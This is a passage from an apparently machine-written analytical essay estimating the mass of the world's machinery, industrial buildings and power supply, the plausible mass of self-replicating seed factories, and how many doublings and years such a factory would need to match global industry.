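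Machine tools must weigh less than the 2 Gt shown in the table above for all equipment for making goods, which also includes looms, bottling lines and much else. Jiang and colleagues estimate that mining and manufacturing use about 40 per cent of new machinery, measured by the carbon emitted in making it. If the same share applied to the metal in the existing stock, mining and manufacturing equipment would account for about 2.9 Gt, close to the 3.2 Gt total for the matching rows of the table (mining, processing materials and making goods).

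Services use another 30 per cent of new machinery on the same measure, more than transport, farming and construction together. This equipment is in places such as hospitals, offices and shops, so anyone trying to match the world's ability to make things could ignore much of it.

### Industrial buildings

Non-residential buildings total 234 Gt in MISO2, but this includes shops, offices, schools and hospitals as well as factories. Nobody has measured the industrial part directly, so Galbraith and colleagues started with MISO2's 524 Gt for all buildings and subtracted 349 Gt of homes, 15 Gt of offices, shops, hotels and restaurants, and 33 Gt of more specialised service buildings such as schools and hospitals. They assigned the remaining 127 Gt to industry and agriculture, but warn that this estimate could be wrong by at least a factor of two.

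The result depends heavily on the estimate for homes. MISO2's figure is 290 Gt, 59 Gt lower than the one used for this result. Subtracting the same 48 Gt of service buildings from MISO2's 234 Gt of non-residential buildings leaves 186 Gt for industry and agriculture.

Satellite data suggest a far smaller mass for industrial and agricultural buildings. Galbraith and colleagues also report a study that measured the volume of the world's buildings from space and multiplied it by the typical mass of a cubic metre of building. Its total was nearly the same, 547 Gt, but it assigned 474 Gt to homes, 33 Gt to other buildings and 41 Gt to buildings that could be either. Even if all of the uncertain 41 Gt is non-residential, subtracting 48 Gt for service buildings leaves only 26 Gt for industry and agriculture.

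Estimates range from 26 to 186 Gt because the studies disagree about what the buildings are for, although they nearly agree on the mass of all buildings together. The low figure is suspect because a satellite can measure a building's height more easily than it can tell a workshop from a block of flats. The high figure depends on how the modellers divided the world's cement and gravel between homes and other buildings, and estimates of non-residential buildings differ more than those of most other uses. There is no good reason to prefer either end of the range.

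Factories may also be less than half of the total. In Galbraith and colleagues' rough allocation, fixed structures for making goods weigh 38 Gt, those for processing materials 13 Gt, and those for storage and logistics 56 Gt. A replicating system would need some storage, but it might need far less than an economy that ships goods through warehouses to billions of customers.

### Power stations and grids

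Power stations weigh about 8.4 Gt, and electricity grids with their transformers another 1.7 Gt. Galbraith and colleagues take both figures from an earlier study of the power sector in 2017. They put the uncertainty at about 50 per cent for the grids and a factor of four for the power stations. Their summary table instead gives 3 Gt for grids, so the total is between 10 and 11.5 Gt.

This total includes the concrete in hydroelectric dams, so it is a poor guide to the mass of a new power supply. A replicating system that ran on solar panels would need no dams, and one that burned gas would need pipelines and refineries as well as power stations. The world's pipelines weigh about 3 Gt (1.8 Gt in Matitia's inventory), and the equipment that extracts and refines fossil fuels weighs 0.7 Gt. Both figures are small compared with the 160 Gt uncertainty in the mass of buildings.

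### Mass against money

Economists usually measure industry by the value of its capital, which is easier to find than its mass. But machines lose book value much faster than they go out of use. A car loses about half its value in five years, and most cars stay in use much longer.

Jiang and colleagues measured the gap by calculating the machinery footprint in two ways. The first keeps a machine's metal in the stock until the machine retires, while the second removes it at the rate accountants write down the machine's value. In Japan, the United States and Germany, the first method gave a stock two to three times as large as the second.

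A simple example shows how a gap of this size arises. Suppose firms buy one tonne of machinery a year, each machine lasts 18 years, and its value falls by 13 per cent a year. Eventually 18 tonnes are in service, but their book value equals that of 7.7 tonnes of new machinery, so the physical stock is 2.3 times the depreciated one. If purchases grow by 10 per cent a year, the ratio falls to 1.9, because more of the machines are new. This is why the gap is smaller in China and Turkey, which built up much of their machinery recently. It should widen as their machines age.

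An estimate of the target mass that divides book value by the price per tonne of new machinery would therefore be two to three times too low in rich countries, and would understate the number of doublings needed there by one to one and a half. Old machines with no book value still do useful work, and the replicating system would have to outweigh them too.

There is still a case for using book value. An old lathe may be slow and break down often, so new machinery could match the output of the existing stock with less mass. Measuring by mass also equates a tonne of bulldozer with a tonne of chip-making equipment, although the chip-making equipment costs vastly more and is much harder to make. A replicating system could therefore match the world's machinery in mass and still be unable to produce much of what that machinery produces.

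Even within one sector, output doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to mass. Jiang and colleagues found that in manufacturing, 1 per cent more machinery went with about 0.8 per cent more value added. The figure was less than 0.5 per cent in mining and agriculture, and about 1 per cent or more in transport, utilities and services. These are correlations from economies that also need workers, so a fully automated system might behave differently.

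The age of the stock also affects how much new machinery it needs. In rich countries over the past decade, 80 per cent or more of the metal in new machinery went into replacing worn-out machines, whereas in China about half went into expansion. A replicating system would have no old machines to replace at first.

### Four target masses

| Target | Low (Gt) | High (Gt) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools and robots | 0.1 | 2 |
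| All machinery | 4 | 13 |
| Machinery, industrial buildings and power supply | 40 | 210 |
| All materials in use | 1,100 | 1,600 |

The low value for machine tools and robots is based on the guess of 20 million machine tools, and robots are too light to change it. The high value is the mass of all equipment for making goods. This row is the right target if the question is when a replicating system could match the world's capacity to make machines. But it is narrow, because machine tools need steel and electricity, and most of the equipment that produces those is in the other rows.

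The low value for all machinery is the lower estimate from steel and covers only mechanical equipment. The high value is MISO2's 13 Gt. The most likely mass is about half the high value, which would reduce the opening calculation by one doubling.

The third target adds industrial and agricultural buildings to the machinery, 26 Gt to the low value and 186 Gt to the high one, and adds 10 Gt to both for power stations and grids. Buildings account for most of the mass, so this target applies only if the replicating system needs buildings as heavy as today's. A system that worked outdoors or under light sheds could match the world's industrial output with far less mass.

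The range for all materials in use runs from the 2016 total to the top of the 2026 projection, both from the previous section.

The other three targets are based on data from between 2011 and 2021, and machinery has been growing quickly. Its metal footprint more than doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 4 per cent a year. If that continued, the world's machinery would weigh about 50 per cent more in 2026 than in 2016. 13 Gt is still a fair high value, because taking private cars, furniture, clothing and household appliances out of the 2016 figure leaves roughly 9 Gt, which ten years of growth would bring to about 14 Gt.

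## How much a seed factory would weigh

Engineers have proposed seed factories weighing from 50 kilograms to more than 400 tonnes, but nobody has built one. The lightest designs depend on steel, electronics or computing from outside. A seed that made everything for itself would probably weigh more than 100 tonnes, though nobody knows how much more.

### The 100-tonne lunar factory

The NASA team divided its lunar seed into subsystems, for which Freitas and Gilbreath give these masses:

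| Subsystem | Task | Mass (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Turn soil into metals, gases and reagents | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Cast and machine parts, make electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Store parts, join them, repair machines | 6.1–7.2 |
| Solar canopy | Generate electricity | 22 |
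| Central computer | Control the factory | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | Guide robots outside the factory | 1 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

Chemical processing accounts for three-quarters of the gap between the two totals, and fabrication for nearly all the rest. These two subsystems do most of the copying, and the team knew the least about them.

The low total is too small for a seed that makes its own chips. It includes only 137 kg for fabrication, although the team listed 3 tonnes for electronics alone. Freitas and Merkle cite an appendix to the NASA report that puts the chip plant at 7 tonnes. Adding a chip plant would raise the low total to 66 to 70 tonnes.

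The high total probably leaves out some of the power supply. The factory needs 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts (MW), depending mostly on the chemistry, but its canopy of solar cells and supports weighs 22 tonnes in every case. If that is enough for the nominal need of 1.7 MW, then 11.5 MW would take about 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed.

The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much on the Moon. The figure also fell within the range set by an earlier estimate of 433 tonnes for an interstellar seed and estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves. NASA's former administrator, Robert Frosch, had already used the figure in public, and the team thought a definite number would help people picture an unfamiliar idea.

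The one engineering reason for the 100-tonne figure was that some equipment has a minimum practical size. The acid plant that extracts metals from soil can't practically weigh less than about a tonne, and the seed has two of them at 1.25 tonnes each. Engineers could therefore shrink the seed by only about a fifth before having to redesign its chemistry. That makes 100 tonnes look close to the minimum for this design, but it may not be enough, because the team sized the subsystems to produce 100 tonnes a year and did not list every machine needed to make every part.

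### Heavier and lighter proposals

| Proposal | Mass | Supplies from outside | State of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstellar probe, 1980 | 433 or 443 t | None after arrival | Preliminary sketch |
| NASA lunar factory, 1980 | 63–146 t | Perhaps instructions | Estimates by subsystem |
| Staged lunar industry, 2016 | 12–83 t landed | Electronics and robots at first | Itemised first set, simple model of the rest |
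| One-tonne lunar seed, 2016 | 1 t | As little as possible | Motor prototypes |
| Desert colony, 1995 | About 20 kg per machine | Very little | Paper study |
| Autofac, 2024 | 50 kg | Steel, electronics, power, computing | Essay with rough arithmetic |

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the heaviest seed. Its starship adapts Project Daedalus, an existing design for a probe that could not copy itself. The NASA report gives the seed's mass as 433 tonnes and Surf Wiki gives it as 443, a difference too small to matter here. Freitas based the seed's mix of 84 chemical elements on the materials that the United States consumed between 1972 and 1976, which may have little to do with what the machines would contain.

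A more recent proposal starts with a set of machines that cannot copy itself. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) modelled a lunar industry that develops over six generations. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes: 2 tonnes of power equipment, 2.6 tonnes of chemical plants and metal-refining equipment, 2 tonnes of 3D printers, and 1.1 tonnes of excavators, robots and a machine that makes solar cells.

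The first generation makes cruder machines out of poor alloys, so the second generation weighs 2.5 times as much as it would if built from good materials. Later generations recover the lost quality. They make 90 per cent of their own electronics in the third generation, 99 per cent in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. Operators on Earth control the first robots, so the early generations also lack closure in information.

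The 7.7 tonnes are therefore only the first delivery. Metzger and colleagues would land 12 tonnes in all if the industry grew slowly, and end with 156 tonnes of equipment. If it grew as fast as possible, they would land 41 tonnes and end with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment. If the robots took three times as long to assemble things, the landed mass would rise to 83 tonnes, unless the industry grew on a longer schedule.

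In the slow scenario, the industry stays near 100 tonnes for several generations, and Metzger and colleagues note that this matches the NASA figure. The match is weak evidence, because they created the plateau by deliberately halving the production rate.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (October 2026) reproduces the first set's mass of 7.675 tonnes and finds that the set would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year if all eight printers deposit 0.5 kg an hour and every part passes inspection. But Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial printers of their time deposited only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At 0.1 kg an hour, the same output would need 40 printers. The first set would then weigh nearly 16 tonnes before any extra power equipment, and it still could not make chips.

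The one-tonne seed is much less specific. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, uses the figure to show how copying would spread the cost of a launch. He assumes that landing a tonne on the Moon costs $2 billion, or $2 million per kilogram, so a thousand copies would bring the cost down to $2,000 per kilogram. The same calculation works for a seed of any mass, so it isn't evidence that a tonne is enough.

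Ellery works on electric motors because almost every machine a seed needs contains them. One prototype, driven by wires that contract when heated, turned only about once a second. His group then tried a conventional motor and printed the steel layers of its core, but the printed struts joining the layers would let stray currents flow and waste power. He expected the work to take a long time but saw no fundamental obstacle.

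The two lightest figures are hard to compare with the rest. In the 1990s, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed desert machines of about 20 kg each, but the seed would be a whole colony, because different machines would dig, carry and process material. In 2024, the engineer Carl Feynman proposed the Autofac, a metal shed about a metre across, full of robot arms and small machine tools. He calculated its mass of 50 kg by starting from an ordinary machine shop weighing 6,250 kg and reducing every length to a fifth, which divides the volume and mass by 125.

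To copy itself, an Autofac would take in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and most of its software would run in a distant data centre. Feynman estimates that 92 per cent of what it needs, by weight, is steel, 6 per cent is lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent is everything else. He would add a steel mill and windmills later. He estimates, partly from a guess at the smallest practical furnace, that one mill could supply about 15,000 Autofacs. Those Autofacs would weigh 750 tonnes in total, so a colony large enough to use its own steel mill fully would be heavier than the NASA seed.

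### What engineers have built

Engineers have so far built machines that assemble copies of themselves from supplied parts, or make a few of their own parts. The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, makes its own plastic parts. Ellery lists the parts it cannot make, including its threaded rods, motors, electronics and sensors.

*Robotic Budding* (October 2026) describes robots built from identical modules. A robot collects loose modules and joins them into a second robot of the same size, which then separates and works independently. This worked with two different body shapes. It is a hardware version of von Neumann's machine surrounded by spare parts, except that the spare parts are complete modules. The paper presents the work as a preliminary demonstration, without a full quantitative evaluation.

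Robots have also started working in robot factories. The Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 with a planned output of 10,000 humanoid robots a year. *Бъдещето е тук* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, says that robots there unpack, sort and arrange components and carry them to assembly stations. People still work at the plant, and MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work the robots do on their own.

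The American company 1X does something similar at its factory in Hayward, California. TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux* describes a company video in which 1X's Neo robots carry and sort parts in a plant with 200 employees. Both factories show that robots can replace some of the labour in making robots. They are little help in estimating the mass of a seed, because suppliers elsewhere make many of the parts and materials, including the Nvidia processors in Neo.

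### Closure in numbers

Suppose that a replicating system has to import a share f of the mass of every machine it builds. Growing from a seed of mass m to a target mass M means building M − m of new machinery, so the total imports are

f × (M − m) ≈ f × M

because m is tiny compared with M. The mass of the seed has almost no effect on the result. At 1 per cent and a target of 13 Gt, a 1-tonne seed and a 100-tonne seed both need 130 million tonnes of imported parts.

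Imported electronics alone would keep f above 1 per cent for a while. In Metzger and colleagues' first set, the electronics weigh about 390 kg, or 5 per cent of the total. If a system with the same proportions made 99 per cent of its own electronics, it would still import 0.05 per cent of its mass, or 6.5 million tonnes on the way to 13 Gt. For total imports to weigh no more than a 100-tonne seed, f would have to be below 8 parts per billion.

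These totals do not include repairs. If machines lasted 20 years, a 13 Gt system would have to replace 650 million tonnes of machinery a year. If 1 per cent of that were imported, it would add 6.5 million tonnes of imports a year.

A fixed supply of imports turns exponential growth into linear growth. Suppose a 100-tonne seed doubles every year, imports 1 per cent of the mass it adds, and can buy 10,000 tonnes of parts a year. The supply is enough for the first 14 doublings, which bring the system to 1.6 million tonnes, but the next would need 16,000 tonnes of parts. From then on the system could add only a million tonnes a year, and reaching 13 Gt would take about 13,000 years. Metzger and colleagues note that without full closure, the mass to be launched grows exponentially, and within a few decades even computer chips become too expensive to send.

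Cutting f to zero is costly too, partly because many elements are rare. Freitas and Gilbreath measure the cost with an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the factory extracts, which the team set at 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the lunar soil they used, so a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that is 1 per cent copper needs about 750 kg.

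If the factory extracts all its elements from the same soil, the scarcest one determines the ratio of soil processed to machinery built. A seed using the 84 elements of American industry would have to process almost 3,000 kg of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. The NASA team reduced the list to 18 elements, which cut the ratio to 45. For both lists, a ratio between 2 and 14 was enough for more than 90 per cent closure, so the last few per cent account for most of the digging. The team suggested that importing 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper.

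The problem is easier on Earth, where geological processes have concentrated copper into ores. But ores of different metals lie in different places, so a seed at a single site would have to buy most of its metals or open mines far away.

### Could a complete seed weigh 100 tonnes or less?

One argument for a small seed is that a few machines can make many different parts, so a factory needs far fewer kinds of machine than kinds of part. Freitas and Zachary describe a system of six computer-controlled machine tools that the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand ran in the 1970s. It could make about 500 different parts, with three operators and a supervisor on each shift.

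Designers can also shorten the list of parts. Feynman thinks that four sizes of machine screw would be enough and that hardened steel tools could replace the carbide ones machinists now use. He adds that copies need not lose precision, because toolmakers worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones.

Machines have also become lighter since 1980. Metzger and colleagues estimate, partly from field tests, that they need only about 0.4 tonnes of excavators, whereas the NASA team allowed 16 tonnes for mining and paving robots. Metzger's industry initially makes a quarter as much as NASA's, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

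A small seed might also leave out the machines that are hardest to make and build them later. Metzger and colleagues compare their plan to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and working back up to the present, except that the technology has already been invented.

Against this, every machine that a designer adds to fill a gap has parts of its own, and some of those need further machines. If each part on the original list requires on average k new parts in the machines that make it, and each of those requires k more, then a list of P parts grows to

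P × (1 + k + k² + …) = P / (1 − k)

The list doubles in length if k is 0.5, becomes ten times as long if k is 0.9, and never ends if k is 1 or more. A closed list exists, because the world's industry has one, but that doesn't show whether the shortest closed list would fit in 100 tonnes. The dispute about the size of the seed depends on k, which nobody has measured for a small factory.

From the available numbers, 100 tonnes looks too small for a seed factory. If it had one machine for each of the 402 industries in Binder's tables, the machines would average about 250 kg each, a quarter of the mass of the smallest practical acid plant. A seed doesn't need many of these industries, such as brewing and sofa making, but most of the rest require several kinds of machine.

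Chips are the hardest case. Ellery writes that a modern chip plant uses about 30 physical and chemical processes and costs around $10 billion, and concludes that such a plant cannot be part of a self-replicating system. The NASA team's 7-tonne plant would leave about 230 kg for each process. If each process needed just one 5-tonne machine, which is a modest guess, the plant would weigh 150 tonnes without its building. Metzger and colleagues, who expect to make chips on the Moon by the fifth generation, first set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories.

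Ellery suggests doing without modern chips and looking at older kinds of computing, such as relays and vacuum tubes. These might work for a machine tool, but they could not run the AI that the modern argument for seed factories depends on, so that computing would have to come from somewhere else.

A seed restricted to a few materials would also probably be slower than the industry it was meant to overtake. Manufacturers use carbide tools and moulded plastic because they are faster or cheaper, and hardened tool steel needs uncommon metals of its own. Metzger and colleagues also doubt that a compact, self-contained factory is the right model. They avoid the term "self-replicator" because neither businesses nor industries copy themselves as complete sets, and even living species depend on many others to survive. They expect a lunar industry to spread across specialised sites that trade with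 one another, with perhaps a single laboratory making chips for all of them.

On this evidence, 1 tonne is not a credible mass for a complete seed, and 100 tonnes is optimistic. A complete seed with one 25-tonne production line for each of the 402 industries would weigh about 10,000 tonnes. This is only an illustration, and the true minimum could be ten times higher or lower.

Seeds of 1 to 100 tonnes still make sense for an actor that can buy what it cannot make. The starting mass then counts only the actor's own machinery, and the actor depends on outside industry, which could refuse to sell. To become independent, it would have to build the missing industries before the supply ran short. In the example above, the supply would run short after 14 of the 27 doublings, when the system would weigh 1.6 million tonnes and have far more room for a chip plant than the seed did.

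## How many doublings lie between the seed and the target

A seed factory of 1 to 100 tonnes would need 25 to 34 doublings to weigh as much as all the world's machinery, and 33 to 41 to weigh as much as everything people have built and still use. The table gives the number of doublings from each seed to a low and a high mass for each of the four targets. It also includes the 7.3 Gt metal footprint of machinery that Jiang and colleagues calculated for 2019.

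| Target | Mass (Gt) | From 1 t | From 10 t | From 100 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools and robots, low | 0.1 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 19.9 |
| Machine tools and robots, high | 2 | 30.9 | 27.6 | 24.3 |
| All machinery, low | 4 | 31.9 | 28.6 | 25.3 |
| All machinery, metal footprint | 7.3 | 32.8 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| All machinery, high | 13 | 33.6 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| Machinery, industrial buildings and power supply, low | 40 | 35.2 | 31.9 | 28.6 |
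| Machinery, industrial buildings and power supply, high | 210 | 37.6 | 34.3 | 31.0 |
| All materials in use, 2016 | 1,093 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| All materials in use, high projection for 2026 | 1,600 | 40.5 | 37.2 | 33.9 |

### One cell by hand

Take the 10-tonne seed and the 7.3 Gt target. The ratio of the masses is 7.3 billion divided by 10, or 730 million.

Ten doublings multiply a mass by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes slightly fewer, about 9.97. The number 730 million is 730 × 1,000 × 1,000, and the two factors of 1,000 take 19.93 doublings. For the factor of 730, nine doublings give 512, and the remaining factor of 1.43 takes another 0.51 of a doubling. The total is 19.93 + 9 + 0.51 = 29.44 doublings.

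The system weighs 5.4 Gt after 29 doublings and 10.7 Gt after 30, so it passes 7.3 Gt during the thirtieth. If each doubling takes one year, that happens after 29 years and five months.

### How little the masses matter

Halving the seed or doubling the target adds one doubling, however large either was. Going from a 100-tonne seed to a 1-tonne seed adds 6.6 doublings. Choosing all materials in use as the target, instead of the 7.3 Gt of machinery, adds 7.2. Together, the two changes make the ratio of target mass to seed mass 15,000 times larger, but they raise the number of doublings only from 26.1 to 40.0.

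If the target can be as narrow as the world's machine tools, the count ranges from 19.9 to 40.5 doublings. The highest count is only about twice the lowest, although the ratio of target mass to seed mass varies by a factor of 1.6 million.

Most of the disagreements in the last two sections therefore change the schedule very little. *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery* (Hertwich, Liu and Jiang, 2025) takes machinery and equipment from the same MISO2 database that gives 13 Gt, but leaves out vehicles and short-lived products and arrives at about 5 Gt. Using that figure removes 1.4 doublings. The NASA team's low and high totals for its lunar seed, 63 and 146 tonnes, differ by 1.2 doublings. Even the mass of industrial buildings, where the estimates differ sevenfold, changes the third target by only 2.4 doublings.

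The largest uncertainty is the mass of a complete seed. A 10,000-tonne seed, as in the previous section's illustration, would need 20.3 doublings to reach 13 Gt. A seed ten times heavier would need 17.0, and one a tenth of the mass would need 23.6. A single 50 kg Autofac would need 37.9, though it depends on outside suppliers for nearly everything.

Doubling the seed's mass saves one doubling time, but someone has to build the extra mass first. If assembling a second 100 tonnes takes longer than one doubling time, the actor does better to start with the first 100 tonnes and let it grow. The smaller seed may not work, though, because some equipment has a minimum practical size.

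Buying more machinery later helps even less. Suppose an actor starts with 100 tonnes and buys another 100 tonnes at the end of every doubling time. After n doublings the system weighs

100 × (2ⁿ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + 2 + 1) = 100 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

tonnes, which is almost exactly what 200 tonnes at the start would have become. Over 27 doublings the actor would buy 2,700 tonnes of extra machinery and finish one doubling sooner. The first few purchases account for nearly all of that gain.

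The doubling time affects the total time much more than the seed's mass does. For a 100-tonne seed, a 13 Gt target and a doubling time of one year, doubling the seed's mass saves as much time as shortening the doubling time by two weeks.

### Sizes along the way

The table tracks the mass of a system that grows from a 100-tonne seed and compares each mass with something the system has just outweighed. The national figures are Jiang and colleagues' metal footprints for 2019, which probably overstate the metal in the machines.

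| Doublings | Mass of the system | Heavier than |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 t | 15,000 Autofacs, enough to keep one small steel mill busy (750 t) |
| 9 | 51,200 t | The largest lunar industry in the staged plan (40,000 t) |
| 10 | 102,400 t | A large aircraft carrier (about 100,000 t) |
| 16 | 6.6 million t | Ten million industrial robots (5 million t) |
| 20 | 105 million t | The world's machine tools, on the low guess (0.1 Gt) |
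| 21 | 210 million t | Machinery in Germany, or in South Korea (0.2 Gt each) |
| 22 | 419 million t | Machinery in India (0.3 Gt) |
| 23 | 839 million t | Machinery in Japan (0.6 Gt) |
| 24 | 1.7 Gt | Machinery in the United States (1.1 Gt) |
| 25 | 3.4 Gt | Machinery in China (2.3 Gt) |
| 27 | 13.4 Gt | All machinery, vehicles and short-lived products (13 Gt) |

The system needs 21 doublings to match Germany and three and a half more to match China. At one doubling a year, its owner would have less machinery than any large industrial country for two decades, then overtake all of them in under four years.

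Whatever the seed and target, the system weighs less than 1 per cent of its target until 6.6 doublings before the end, because 6.6 is the base-2 logarithm of 100. With a 100-tonne seed and a 13 Gt target, it reaches 1 per cent after 20.3 doublings, three-quarters of the way through the schedule. With a 1-tonne seed, it reaches 1 per cent four-fifths of the way through.

Such a system would be hard to notice in statistics on the world's machinery. Jiang and colleagues' figures imply that the existing stock grows by about 0.3 Gt a year. A system that doubles yearly adds its own mass each year, so it would add less than the world's ordinary growth until it weighed 0.3 Gt, after about 21.5 doublings. Estimates of the stock are also uncertain by several gigatonnes. An inspector would do better to look for the sites, since 100,000 tonnes of machinery is hard to hide, although it may be easy to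 mistake for an ordinary factory.

A pause in growth delays the target by the length of the pause, whether the system weighs 200 tonnes or 200 million tonnes at the time. An early pause looks harmless because so little machinery is idle.

An actor might also get what it wants long before its factory reaches the mass of the world's industry. Freitas and Merkle describe a calculation that a NASA working group made in 1979, the year before the lunar factory study. The group wanted to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough for satellites that would generate 500 gigawatts. It estimated that 100 tons of machinery would take 6,000 years to do this if the machinery could not replicate, and less than 20 years if it could.

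The gap is so large because 6,000 such factories could make the cells in one year, and one factory becomes 6,000 after only 12.6 doublings. If making the cells takes one year of a 20-year schedule, about a year and a half is left for each doubling. The machinery in the 6,000 factories would weigh 600,000 tons, less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of the world's machinery.

### Generations and doublings

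Writers on self-replicating machines often count generations, and a generation need not be a doubling. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery writes that a population of machines grows roughly as

(1 + x)ⁿ

where x is the number of offspring that each machine makes per generation and n is the number of generations. The 1 is there because the parent keeps working. With one offspring each, the population doubles every generation and reaches 1,024 after ten. With two offspring each it triples, and reaches 2,187 after seven generations and about 1.6 million after thirteen. Ellery can therefore write that a seed makes a thousand copies of itself in under seven generations, although a thousandfold increase is still ten doublings.

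If each factory produces x offspring per generation, total mass doubles log₂(1 + x) times per generation, which is 1 for one offspring, 1.58 for two and 2 for three. Growing from 100 tonnes to 13 Gt, a factor of 130 million, takes 27 doublings. With two offspring per factory, that is 17 generations, since 3¹⁷ is about 129 million.

Fewer generations don't necessarily take less time. Suppose a machine needs a year to build one copy. If it builds one copy and both machines then start copying, the population doubles every year and reaches the target in 27 years. If it builds two copies in turn, and the first waits for the second before starting work, the population triples every two years and needs 34 years. Tripling every year would take 17 years, but each machine would have to make twice its own mass in a year. The population grows faster when machines produce more mass per year or when new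 machines start work sooner, and a count of generations shows neither.

A generation can also contain many doublings. Freitas and Zachary distinguish replication, in which a machine makes a complete copy of itself, from growth, in which it adds to its own mass and keeps its original design. Their lunar factory starts as a circular seed and grows outwards to a planned adult size, with robots mining a ring of soil around its edge. Its mass can double several times before a second factory exists. If a factory grew to 1,024 times its seed mass and then broke up into 1,024 new seeds, each generation would contain ten doublings, and the system would pass 13 Gt in its third generation.

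The factory would have to start new sites long before it completed all 27 doublings. If it stayed at a single site and kept the same mass per square metre, its diameter would grow by a factor of 1.41 with each doubling, or about 11,600 over all 27. A seed 100 metres across would grow to nearly 1,200 kilometres.

In the slow scenario of the staged lunar plan, the industry would stay near 100 tonnes for several generations and then still need all 27 doublings to reach the target.

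### A target that grows

All the counts so far use a fixed target, but the world keeps building machinery. Between 2000 and 2019, the metal footprint in Jiang and colleagues' study grew by 4.2 per cent a year, twice as fast as the economy. At that rate, the footprint doubles in about 17 years.

The opening section's formula for a growing world gives the time to mass parity, the moment when the replicating system and the target weigh the same. With r for the growth rate of the system and w for that of the target, it becomes

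t = ln(M/m) / (r − w)

For a 100-tonne seed and a 7.3 Gt target, ln(M/m) is 18.1. A doubling time of one year means r = 0.693. With w = 0.042, the system reaches the target mass after 18.1 / (0.693 − 0.042) = 27.8 years, compared with 26.1 years if w were zero.

The difference is much larger for slow seeds. The last column of the table assumes that the target stops growing at 26 Gt, for reasons given below.

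| Doubling time | Fixed target, 7.3 Gt (years) | Target growing 4.2% a year (years) | Target growing to 26 Gt, then constant (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 13.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 year | 26.1 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 years | 52 | 59 | 56 |
| 5 years | 131 | 187 | 140 |
| 10 years | 261 | 658 | 280 |

Growth in the world's industry barely affects how long a seed that doubles every month takes to reach the target, but if that growth never stops, a seed that doubles every ten years takes two and a half times as long as it would to reach a fixed target.

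The figures of 187 and 658 years are poor forecasts, though the arithmetic is correct, because growth of 4.2 per cent a year can't continue for centuries. After 187 years at that rate, the world's machinery would have a footprint of about 18,000 Gt, more than sixteen times the mass of everything in use in 2016.

One possible limit to the target's growth is every country becoming as well equipped as the United States, where the metal footprint of machinery is 3.4 tonnes per person. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to 26 Gt. Hertwich and colleagues put the figure at 15 Gt, but they exclude vehicles and some other manufactured goods. Starting from a 100-tonne seed, reaching 15 Gt takes 27.2 doublings and reaching 26 Gt takes 28.0. If the population rose to 10 billion, the larger figure would be 34 Gt, which adds 0.4 of a doubling.

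The broadest target is the world's material stocks. The University of Klagenfurt quotes Wiedenhofer as saying that these would quadruple if every country had as much per person as the industrialised nations. That would add two doublings, so a 100-tonne seed would need about 35 instead of 33.

These limits are not firm. Jiang and colleagues see signs that machinery has stopped growing in some sectors of rich countries, such as mining, and the British and Polish stocks have stayed at around 1 tonne per person. But they find no sign that the world total is levelling off. Much of the growth since 2000 came from China, whose stock per person rose eightfold, and growth there may slow as the country catches up.

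Automation could instead make the target grow faster. Hertwich and colleagues expect extra demand from autonomous machines and service robots, and the rest of the world could use the technology behind the seed to build its own machinery faster. If this raised the target's growth to 10 per cent a year with no upper limit, a seed that doubled yearly would need 30.5 years, less than three years longer than before. A seed that doubled every five years would need about 470 years, and it would never reach mass parity if the target grew by more than 13.9 per cent a year.

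Starting later adds little to the number of doublings needed. If the target mass grows by 4.2 per cent a year, each year of delay adds 0.06 of a doubling, so a decade's delay adds 0.6.

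## How long the doublings would take

The table below shows how long 27, 33 and 40 doublings would take, at doubling times from a day to three years. It assumes a fixed target mass, which matters little unless the doubling time is several years. A 100-tonne seed reaches 13 Gt after 27 doublings and roughly the mass of everything people have built and still use after 33. A 1-tonne seed takes 40 doublings to reach that same mass.

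| Doubling time | 27 doublings | 33 doublings | 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 27 days | 33 days | 40 days |
| 1 week | 6 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 5 weeks | 2.6 years | 3.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 6 months | 13.5 years | 16.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 27 years | 33 years | 40 years |
| 3 years | 81 years | 99 years | 120 years |

The schedule is about 50% longer in the right column than in the left, and 1,100 times longer in the bottom row than in the top. People have proposed or discussed figures close to the one in each row, and their methods range from a guess to a calculation covering the whole American economy.

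### The assumed year

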